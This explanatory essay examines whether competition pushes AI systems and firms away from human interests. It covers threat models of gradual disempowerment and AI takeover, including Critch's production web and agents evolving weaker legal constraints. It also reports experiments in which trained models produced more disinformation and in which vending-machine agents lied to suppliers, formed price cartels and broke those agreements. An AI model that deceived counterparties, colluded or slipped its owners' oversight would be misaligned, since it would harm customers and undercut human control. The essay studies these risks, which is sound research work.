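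This protection works only if the firm soon loses money from its mistakes. A bank that wrongly refuses loans to good customers may never find out. If the damage takes 15 years to appear and the odds grow by 50% a year, firms without review will already have most of the market when it does. Many mistakes may also happen at once and cause a visible crash, because many firms use copies of the same model. Hadfield and Koh compare this with the 2010 "Flash Crash", in which automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

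Some buyers may pay for human review. If 30% of customers insist on it, firms without it can't get more than 70% of the market. Patients and parents might well insist, but an automated factory buying steel would have less reason to.

Law can remove the advantage by requiring the same review of every firm in a market, but existing law sometimes favors AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers of people must comply with safety rules, minimum wages and payroll taxes that have few equivalents for AI. If a worker costs $100 a day, including $30 in tax, and an AI system can do the job for $80, the employer saves $20 by switching. Without the tax, the worker would cost $70, which is $10 less than the AI system. The government could change the result by taxing both in the same way.

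### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a hypothetical scenario in which this kind of competition ends in human extinction. Technology companies develop software that helps managers run their firms, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Firms that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other because they can negotiate much faster than firms run by people. Within a few years, the automated companies replace nearly all of their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

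This "production web" sells people many goods at very low prices. Its companies trade in digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, so auditors can no longer follow the money. Even board members can't tell "whether these companies are serving or merely appeasing humanity." Courts don't help, because they judge competition cases by harm to consumers and the goods are cheap. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, resources that people need but machines don't.

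Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. Some countries then offer looser rules and their economies boom, so the stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance.

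He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to hold one person back. Similarly, fixing one company's AI might achieve little if a rival took that company's place. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as align individual systems.

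The story doesn't fully explain why the companies stop serving their owners, who need drinking water too. Perhaps boards gradually give up control to save time. At first, an AI chief executive might consult the board before every large deal, which takes a week. When rivals begin to close deals the same day, the board tells it to stop asking. Every board might prefer that all boards be consulted, but a board that insisted on it alone would lose deals to faster rivals. The AI follows its instructions while the company moves away from what the board would have chosen with more time.

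Boards that see this happening could ask governments to set a common rule, and AI advisers could help negotiate it. That would be much easier for 20 large companies than for thousands of small ones in different countries.

The effect of competition also depends on how much it costs to look after people. Imagine two equally large groups of companies that earn 10% a year on their capital. One group reinvests everything, while the other spends the equivalent of 5% of its capital each year on things people want. After about 50 years, the first group is ten times as large. If the second group spends only 0.1%, the same gap takes about 2,500 years to develop. A very rich economy could support everyone for a small fraction of its wealth, so competition needn't squeeze people out quickly. But that fraction would rise if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think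 this is how people in a wealthy economy could end up struggling to meet basic needs.

### Natural selection among AI agents

Selection can also act on the AI agents themselves. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI agents will vary, that companies will copy the successful ones, and that the most successful will often have traits people dislike.

His example is an agent's side-constraints, the rules it must respect while pursuing its goal. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when doing so is profitable. If breaking a rule earns $100,000 and the fine is $1 million, the second agent profits on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 10%. Companies that copy the more profitable agent will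 spread the weaker constraint, even if nobody prefers it for its own sake.

Hendrycks expects oversight to weaken in a similar way. People check an agent's work carefully at first but stop after months without an error. They then give the agent vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

Selection could work much faster on AI than on animals because its effect depends on the number of generations, and AI generations can be very short. A trait whose odds grow by 5% per generation needs 94 generations to go from 1% to half of a population. If companies replace their agents every six months, that takes 47 years. If they replace them every week, it takes less than two years.

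However, people do most of the selecting, and they can select for obedience, as shepherds did with sheepdogs. An agent that ignores its instructions is usually a bad product. Agents may also vary less if most companies get them from the same few providers. Hendrycks accepts that some developers could build safe agents but expects less careful developers to outcompete them. That outcome again depends on the size of the advantage, which he does not estimate. He presents his scenario as speculative.

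His argument also relies on a broad meaning of "selfish". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which draws heavily on his paper, applies the word to any trait that expands AI's influence at people's expense, even without malice. An AI system that does a job well and leaves people unemployed counts as selfish under this definition. Companies have a clear reason to spread that trait, but it doesn't follow that they would also spread a tendency to deceive the companies themselves.

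Hendrycks suggests countering selection through the design of agents' motivations, limits on their actions, and institutions that encourage cooperation. Enforcement can also reverse the advantage of breaking the law. If inspectors raised the chance of getting caught from 5% to 20%, the agent that never breaks the law would become the more profitable one.

### Would owning capital preserve people's influence?

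AI could also change who has money to spend. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. In this model, labour's share of GDP falls towards zero, and wages approach the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. If $2 of computing could replace an hour of a translator's time, the translator's hourly wage would move towards $2.

People could still live on profits, dividends and rent, and their spending would keep guiding production. Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that this would last. He compares people to Europe's landowning aristocrats, who had most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution but lost most of their relative power within 100 to 200 years.

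One reason Millidge gives is that when wealth moved from land to factories and railways, owning the old kind of capital did not guarantee a share of the new. Another is that the fastest growth often comes from new companies that outsiders can't invest in, which makes it hard to buy a share of everything. Trammell makes a similar point about AI start-ups in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, noting that the sultan of Oman can invest directly in xAI but an ordinary American retirement saver can't.

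Owners also fail to capture all the value their capital creates. A medieval landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could charge almost all of the surplus as rent. A landlord who rented land to factories couldn't predict their profits. If three factories earn $120, $300 and $1,000 from similar plots and the landlord charges each $100, the landlord gets $300 and the factories keep $1,120. Millidge expects independent AI agents to build up their own capital from value that owners fail to capture in this way.

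Even small losses to AI agents compound as the economy grows. Suppose people own all the capital, and AI agents keep 1% of the gains on it each time the economy doubles. People's share falls by about 0.5% with each doubling and reaches about half after 138 doublings. That takes more than 2,000 years if the economy doubles every 20 years, but less than 12 years if it doubles every month. If AI agents kept half of the gains, people's share would drop below half by the third doubling, although people would become 50% richer with each doubling. This is why Millidge thinks people could live far better than today while losing control of the economy.

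Finally, ownership doesn't guarantee control. Shareholders know much less about a company than its managers do, and someone who owns a small share of many companies has no time to watch each one. AI managers could be faster and harder to follow than human ones. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes a similar point about monarchs, who once owned everything but ended up as figureheads with very little freedom to act.

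### Answers to the aristocracy argument

One reader of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, a repost of Millidge's essay, objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this average counts only the families that kept their titles, and that most of the old landowning class has disappeared. Either way, the objection is about the heirs' wealth, while Millidge is mainly concerned with their power.

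More importantly, the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats could own property, whereas AI systems can't unless the law changes. If an AI agent earns an unexpected profit today, it belongs to the person or company that runs the agent, so one group of people gains at another's expense. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds no competitive reason to let AI own its capital, since an owner can let an AI system invest freely and still keep the proceeds.

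The law might change for other reasons. Hadfield and Koh discuss giving AI agents legal personhood, so that people could sue an agent when nobody could have foreseen its behaviour. The agent would then need assets for a court to seize. A reform meant to make AI accountable could therefore create the kind of leak that worries Millidge, unless it also limited the assets an agent could accumulate.

Better alignment would address the problem of control. Another reader pointed out that aristocrats would have kept their position if a matching share of industrialists and workers had been fully dedicated to enriching them. AI managers could be that dedicated if developers can align them without making them less competitive. The history of the aristocracy gives no evidence on this, because no landlord ever had such managers.

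A third reader argued that a peaceful loss of power might not be bad, since few people regret the decline of the aristocracy and advanced AI systems might also deserve a share of the future. Whether they deserve one depends partly on whether they have interests of their own. Even if they deserve one, the change would still count as drift for people who wanted to keep their influence.

Millidge's remedy is to use AI as a tool and prevent the emergence of independent AI populations that can copy and support themselves. He sees little economic incentive to build such agents. A commenter disagreed, arguing that employees who can pursue long-term goals are worth more, and that the same is probably true of AI. However, a company that wants an agent able to plan for ten years would still not want it to be independent and keep the profits.

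### Would everyone lose influence, or only most people?

In the critics' best case, humans would keep control of the economy, but very few people would share in that control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that the income would go to owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, their owners could copy them cheaply, and competition between the copies would push those wages down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

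According to the critique, it is hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies could lose power if their AI systems were aligned. These leaders would be few enough to negotiate with each other, and they could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. The critique gives a rough guess that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

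The critique adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. Like Shulman, it argues that partial alignment is unlikely to last, since AI systems could work on the problem themselves. These points are less reassuring if people don't want the solution. The critique itself describes a future in which people prefer AI that flatters them, regard warnings as attacks on their way of life, and come to believe that AI systems are entitled to pursue pointless projects. In that future, careful investors would keep some control, but they would be a shrinking minority.

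Economists who assume full automation can reach a similar conclusion about concentration. Trammell expects inequality between owners to become extreme without a highly progressive global tax on capital or the income from it. Poorer countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is importing equipment and knowledge that make their workers more productive.

In *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), a reply to economists, Kulveit argues that they usually change a few parameters of their models and assume the basic structure of the economy will survive, which makes most of their results "irrelevant or actively misleading". An economist commenting on the post largely agreed and said that reviewers dislike unfamiliar assumptions. His warning is fair for models that assume property rights and human owners will remain, since the dispute is about whether they will.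 But it doesn't show that those assumptions are wrong, and Kulveit and colleagues have no tested model of their own to offer instead.

For most people, the difference between the two outcomes may be small. If 1,000 families owned nearly all the capital, human spending would still guide production, but most of that spending would be theirs. Everyone else would have lost their wages and their ability to strike. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that the owners would also have less reason to care about them. The market could meet every condition of the first welfare theorem and still direct most of the town's electricity to the families' projects.

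If ownership were concentrated, a government could at least identify the owners and tax them. But capital can move, so a country that taxes it heavily may lose investment to one that doesn't, as in Critch's story about countries that relax their rules. This is a strong reason to make the tax global. One country could tax the data centres already on its territory, but their owners might build the next ones elsewhere.

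## What do experiments with competing AI agents show?

Arguments about competition lead to opposing predictions about how AI agents will behave when they compete for customers. Researchers have begun to test these predictions, mostly in simulated markets, where they know which of the agents' claims are false and can change one condition at a time.

### Training on what audiences choose

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to appeal to an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini used short biographies to simulate 20 people, who chose between the messages.

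El and Zou compared two ways of training models. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained a model to produce the messages that most of the audience had preferred. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict what audience members thought of each message. They tested the models on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to flag harmful messages. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

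| What GPT-4o flagged | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populism in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| Populism in campaign statements | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
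| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Disinformation on social media | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

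The rate rose after both kinds of training in nine of the ten rows, but by very different amounts. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57%, which is only about five more misleading pitches per 1,000. Its social media disinformation almost tripled, adding about 31 false posts per 1,000. The exception was Llama's social media disinformation, which fell by more than a quarter.

Some of these changes could be due to chance. The number of Qwen's pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about 9 to 15, and the standard error of that difference is about 5. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is far too large to dismiss as chance. El and Zou's standard deviations come from running GPT-4o's check three times, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. Populism is also a debatable measure of harm, since El and Zou accept that it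 can reflect genuine public sentiment.

The paper's abstract combines results from different training runs, so the table is a better guide. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, when its misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%, while the deception figure comes from Llama after text feedback. The election figures come from two different models. The "increase in sales" is based on a win rate. Simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's 56.3% of the time, which is 6.3 points above a tie.

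El and Zou showed real people pairs of product descriptions by Llama, one written before it was trained with text feedback and one after, to test whether they would agree with the simulated people. They preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This test covered one model and one task, and participants didn't spend any money.

The harms were less consistent than the gains. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, sex, education and income instead of by biography, the trained models again won more often. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by an average of 19% and 18% in relative terms. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%.

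### Did the false claims win the customers?

Misrepresentation probably explains few of the extra wins. After training on text feedback, Llama gained 5.9 percentage points against its untrained version, while its misrepresentation rose by 0.32 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, misrepresentation would explain only 0.32 of the 5.9 points. For Qwen's social media posts, disinformation could explain at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points gained. The rest must have come from something else, such as livelier writing, or from vague exaggeration that GPT-4o did not flag. In one example, a trained model said that a watch case used "high-quality materials", a claim that El and Zou place in a grey area.

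If that is right, a seller could delete its false claims and keep most of its new customers. But the simulated customers gave it no reason to look for false claims, because they saw only the pitches. After text feedback, a model described the same watch case as soft silicone, a detail missing from the original product description. Someone who bought the case could discover the mistake and return the case, but the simulated customers never received anything. El and Zou suggest that real users might use what they already know to punish fabrications.

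Another possible reason is that, as El and Zou point out, American law already prohibits deceptive sales practices. AI companies can also refuse to train a model for some purposes. OpenAI's training service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o mini for the election task, but they found no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the harm is due to competition, because El and Zou varied the training but always had two messages competing. A monopolist that trained its model on customers' reactions might get the same result, since it too would want more people to buy.

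### Price wars between AI firms

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, studied AI agents that run whole firms. In their first market, five firms sell the same good for 365 simulated days. Each firm pays $1 per unit and $2 a day in overheads. About 30 customers arrive each day, look at a few randomly chosen firms and buy from the cheapest. A firm that runs out of cash closes permanently.

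With customers comparing three firms, the results depended heavily on the model:

| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Final average price, relative to unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

Gemini's firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost. Most went bankrupt, and the survivor then raised its price to more than three times its cost. Sonnet's firms settled on a price they could all sustain, without being told to. Each row covers only three runs, or 15 firms, and the gap between Gemini and GPT is just three bankruptcies.

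Karten and colleagues then told some firms ("stabilising firms") to keep their price above cost whatever their rivals did. When customers saw only one firm each, having three stabilising firms out of five kept bankruptcies at 20% or less for every model. When customers compared three firms, bankruptcies with Gemini fell to 7% only when all five firms were stabilising. When customers compared all five, more than 65% of firms failed even when all were stabilising.

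This seems to contradict the earlier example of the plumbers, where an agent saved its principal money by comparing 44 quotes, but those plumbers stayed in business. In *Agent Bazaar*, customers who see all five prices buy everything from the cheapest firm. According to the profit formula, the simulation also takes 5% of each firm's cash every day, so a firm that starts with $500 and sells nothing goes bankrupt after about 51 days, even if it never prices below cost. No new firms can enter, although in most real markets a price of three times cost would attract some. The experiment is good evidence that some models price recklessly, but it probably exaggerates how easily a market would collapse.

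### Would training for stability help customers?

Karten and colleagues next trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to keep the market healthy. During training, the share of firms that survived rose from 21% to 87%, and the price settled near $2. Survival among untrained firms in the same market also rose, from 0% to 68%, because the trained firms no longer joined in driving prices down.

It is less clear that customers gained. With five firms and 30 sales a day, the average cost of a unit is about $1.33, including overheads but not the tax on cash. A stable price of $2 is about 50% above that. Customers would prefer $2 to the $3.42 they paid after the crash under Gemini, but a price of $1.50 might be better still. A competition authority might also be concerned that the firms had all learned not to follow each other's price cuts.

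Karten and colleagues measure success with an Economic Alignment Score, which averages stability, resistance to fraud, "welfare" and profit. "Welfare" here means the market's survival rate, and no part of the score counts the price customers pay. The trained model scored 0.79, ahead of Sonnet 4.6 at 0.60, GPT 5.4 at 0.38 and a model 45 times its size. It had practised in the same two kinds of market that the score covers, so the ranking overstates its achievement. Larger models did not reliably score higher. Mistral 7B scored 0.57, and the much larger Hermes 4 405B scored 0.18.

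### Fake sellers in a used-car market

The second market in *Agent Bazaar* uses the lemons problem to test buyers. Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One deceptive agent secretly controls three, six or nine of the sellers. All its cars are in poor condition and worth $5,000, but it advertises them as being in better condition and writes each seller's listings in a different style.

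Buyers can't inspect a car, but they see up to five listings with the price and the seller's reputation, and they remember their last ten purchases. After each purchase they can vote on whether the description was accurate. When a fake seller account's approval falls below 30%, the deceptive agent abandons it and opens a new one, which starts at 80%.

Even so, the buyers avoided most of the fraud. With three fake sellers, less than 5% of revenue went to them. With nine fake sellers out of twelve, they got 10% to 17%, depending on which of three leading models did the buying. But honest sellers suffered too, because buyers became more cautious and made only about six bids per round instead of ten.

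Karten and colleagues found that ordinary buyers did not systematically use reputation, although honest sellers had near-perfect scores and fake sellers' scores fell to 40% or 50%. In a test with six fake sellers, the researchers told Gemini buyers what each quality of car usually costs, warned them that some sellers misrepresent their cars, and asked them to weigh the description against the seller's reputation. These instructions cut the fake sellers' share of revenue by about 30%, and buyers went from large losses to nearly breaking even.

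Training added less. Qwen's detection of fake sellers rose from 88% to 92%, although the number of fakes also grew during training, and the trained buyer still bought from fake sellers 11% of the time. Changing the marketplace might work better than improving the buyer. If new accounts started with no reputation or required a deposit, sellers would have less reason to abandon an account with a bad reputation and open another. Karten and colleagues did not test such a rule.

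The researchers designed the fake sellers in this market to be dishonest, so the experiment measures how well buyers cope with fraud. It can't show whether competition would make honest sellers dishonest.

### When the fastest seller wins

A market can also reward speed over quality when everyone is honest. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which customers' agents ask businesses' agents for offers. With ideal search, the best models came close to the best possible result for customers, but their choices became much worse as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave fast responses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better ones.

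Suppose a café's agent takes ten seconds to work out a suitable menu for a customer's party, while a rival's agent immediately sends everyone the same menu. If customers' agents usually accept the first offer, the café will soon stop tailoring menus. A marketplace could remove the reward for speed by holding all offers until a deadline and showing them in random order, although an agent might still favour whichever offer it read first.

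### Lying to suppliers

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has had the newest models compete at running simulated vending-machine businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs one machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates, sets prices and answers complaints, and its score is the money it has at the end. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other.

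Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes tests from September. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games and made $10,530 on average, compared with $8,094 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. All three models lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

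In one case, Opus 5.5 was paying a supplier $1.35 for a can of soda and had asked to pay $1.00, but the supplier refused. Opus 5.5 then told a second supplier that the first one charged $1.00. The second supplier matched that price without checking the claim, so the lie saved Opus 5.5 35 cents a can, or $350 on 1,000 cans.

This example comes from a game in which Opus 5.5 had no rivals, so competition between sellers can't have caused it. A simpler explanation is that only the final balance counted towards the score. Rivals could still make such lies more common by reducing profit margins. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) similarly found that many small AI-run businesses in a simulated economy went bankrupt, and that the pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose, sometimes leading them to choose harmful ones.

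But models didn't need to lie to succeed. GPT-6 Astra made $15,515 in the solo test, the most of any model, and Andon Labs says it never lied. GPT-6 Sol, which did lie, made $14,428. With so few models, differences in skill could easily hide the effect of honesty on profit. Still, the comparison shows that a company choosing between these two models could get the honest one without giving up profit, although it would pay about eight times as much to run it.

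### When sellers agree not to compete

Collusion differs from deception because the sellers stop competing. A seller that lies is still competing for buyers, and can lose them if they become better informed or a rival is more honest. When sellers fix prices, even a buyer who knows every price can't find a lower one.

Several Claude models formed price cartels in the Arena. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got its rivals to coordinate on prices, and the price of a bottle of water rose to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often than earlier models but also earned less. The next model, Claude Fable 5, reversed the decline in collusion. It was the only one of three competitors to start price collusion in the Arena, and it formed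 cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, according to the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

One such agreement broke down in the July round. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 not to sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when each bottle cost them $1.50. As soon as they agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5 sold no water overnight and matched the new price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then demanded that the simulated management punish Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

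Suppose the three sellers share 30 sales a day equally. At $2.15, each makes 10 × $0.65 = $6.50. If one seller charges $2.14 while the others keep to the agreement, it gets all 30 sales and makes 30 × $0.64 = $19.20. Once the others match its price, each makes $6.40. The cheating seller therefore gains $12.70 on the first day and loses only ten cents a day after that. Customers gain almost nothing, because they still pay 43% more than the bottle cost. Cheating would lose the seller money overall if the others responded by selling at cost for a week, since it would then lose 7 × $6.50 = $45.50.

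Over the six games of that round, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 still finished with slightly less money than GPT-5.6 Sol, about $7,000 compared with about $7,400, according to TechFeed, a news aggregator.

By September the collusion had stopped. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times, rejected it each time and never took part. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude either. The rules had not become stricter. In July the management accepted complaints but never acted on them. The most likely explanation is a change in how Anthropic trained Opus 5.5, but its rivals were also different, and no cartel could form unless at least two models were willing to join.

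These results can change with each new model, sometimes within weeks. A regulator that tested Opus 5 in July would have drawn the wrong conclusion about its successor in September. Inc. Russia adds that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that the researchers regard the results as individual observations rather than a firm basis for comparing the models' trustworthiness.

### High prices without an agreement

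Pricing software can keep prices high without exchanging messages. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning programs repeatedly set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. Unlike the vending-machine cartel, they also punished price cuts. If one program cut its price, the others responded with low prices for a while and then gradually returned to high ones.

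Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that agents built on these models quickly reached high prices on their own. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high the prices went.

Some evidence comes from real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In places with two stations, profit margins rose only if both adopted the software, which suggests that it weakened competition rather than just making each station more efficient. The researchers had no records of which stations used the software, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how prices moved.

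Karten and colleagues present their price wars as the opposite problem. Memory may be one reason for the difference. The programs in the earlier research could learn over many rounds that a price cut leads to retaliation, whereas each firm in *Agent Bazaar* saw only its last three days. Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because Sonnet 4.6 avoided the price war with the same three-day limit. Karten and colleagues also cite research in which the design of the algorithm determined whether prices ended up near the competitive or the monopoly level. A company's choice of pricing software may therefore lead to a price war or to cartel-like prices without the company knowing it.

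### How the experiments compare

| Experiment | What earned a reward | Who could detect deception | How buyers fared | What changed the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Messages that a simulated audience preferred | Nobody, because the audience saw only the messages | They liked the messages more, but most kinds of false or harmful content increased | A different audience removed some of the harms |
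| Karten and colleagues, price market | Profit | Nobody had to, because firms only set prices | With two of three models, they paid less than cost and later more than three times cost | Showing customers fewer prices; telling or training firms to hold their price |
| Karten and colleagues, used cars | Sales for sellers and good value for buyers | Buyers, from prices, reputations and past purchases | They avoided most fraud but bought fewer cars | Telling buyers how to check listings, and to a lesser extent training them |
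| *Magentic Marketplace* | Getting chosen by a customer's agent | Customers' agents | They did well with ideal search and badly in large markets | Better search |
| Andon Labs, Arena | Money at the end of the year | Suppliers, though at least one accepted a false quote | They paid more when sellers colluded | Newer models stopped colluding; nobody tested a new rule |
| Calvano and colleagues | Profit | Nobody had to, because programs only set prices | They paid more than the competitive price | The design of the algorithm, in related research |

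Deception was most successful where the other side could not check a claim, as with El and Zou's audience and the supplier who matched a false price. Used-car buyers, who could use reputations and past purchases as a guide, did much better. This fits the economic argument that competition works when buyers can judge quality. But these experiments differ in many other ways, and no experiment varied only how easy deception was to detect.

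More competition did not consistently help or harm buyers. Comparing more prices made the crash worse in *Agent Bazaar*, but would also make it harder for a cartel member to hide a secret price. Collusion and price wars call for opposite remedies, since telling agents to ignore rivals' price cuts prevents bankruptcies in a price war but could also hold a cartel together.

### What the experiments leave out

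None of these simulations directly tests competition between AI providers. The agents compete as sellers, and the simulations don't model whether users would stop using Opus 5.5 because it lied to a supplier. In the simulations that accompany the convex hull theorem, a user can choose between providers, but those providers are tables of numbers rather than working AI models.

The longest simulations cover one year and usually keep the same models throughout, but real companies would update their agents many times. Qwen's social media disinformation rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79% after one round of training. If each further round had the same proportional effect, the rate would reach about 14% after the second and 40% after the third. If audiences started to notice false posts, it might level off at 5% or fall. We can't predict which would happen from one round of training.

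The simulations also mostly lack repeat customers. A used-car buyer in *Agent Bazaar* remembers ten purchases, but El and Zou's customers choose once and never see the product. No seller in any of the simulations can be taken to court. A model running a simulated vending-machine business risks only that business if it keeps goods it hasn't paid for, while a real company could be successfully sued and lose its suppliers and insurance.

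Andon Labs has also run real machines. By August 2025 it had seven, which used six language models between them, had served more than 500 people and had made over $14,000 in sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Real customers can complain, warn their colleagues and go to another shop. Seven machines are too few for a controlled comparison, but they show that such a comparison is possible.

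### An experiment with real buyers

A better study could put AI-run shops in many office buildings for two years. In half of the buildings, chosen at random, one agent would run the only shop, while in the rest three agents would compete. Independently of that split, half of the buildings would have a liability rule under which any customer or supplier who proved that an agent had made a false claim would receive three times their loss. Every three months, the operators would retrain most of the agents on the profits those agents had made, as a real company might, and leave a few unchanged for comparison.

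Auditors who knew each product's true details and what each supplier had actually charged would check a sample of the agents' messages every three months. They would also tell some customers the truth about what they had bought and ask whether they would buy it again, because ratings alone would miss lies that customers never discovered. To detect collusion, the auditors would compare prices with costs and read the agents' messages to each other.

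Suppose 1% of messages contain false claims in one group and 2% in the other. If every message were independent, auditors would need about 2,300 messages per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But messages from the same building resemble each other. If auditors check 100 messages per building, and the correlation within a building is 0.05, they need about 13,800 messages per group, or 138 buildings. The whole study would need about 276 buildings, because the same buildings can be used to compare one shop with three and liability with none. Testing whether liability makes competition more honest would take about four times as many.

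If false claims grew fastest where three shops competed and nobody was liable, that would support the view that competition rewards misalignment. If they grew just as fast in buildings with a single shop, training agents on sales would be the more likely cause. If they fell over two years because customers kept leaving dishonest shops, the market would have corrected the drift by itself.
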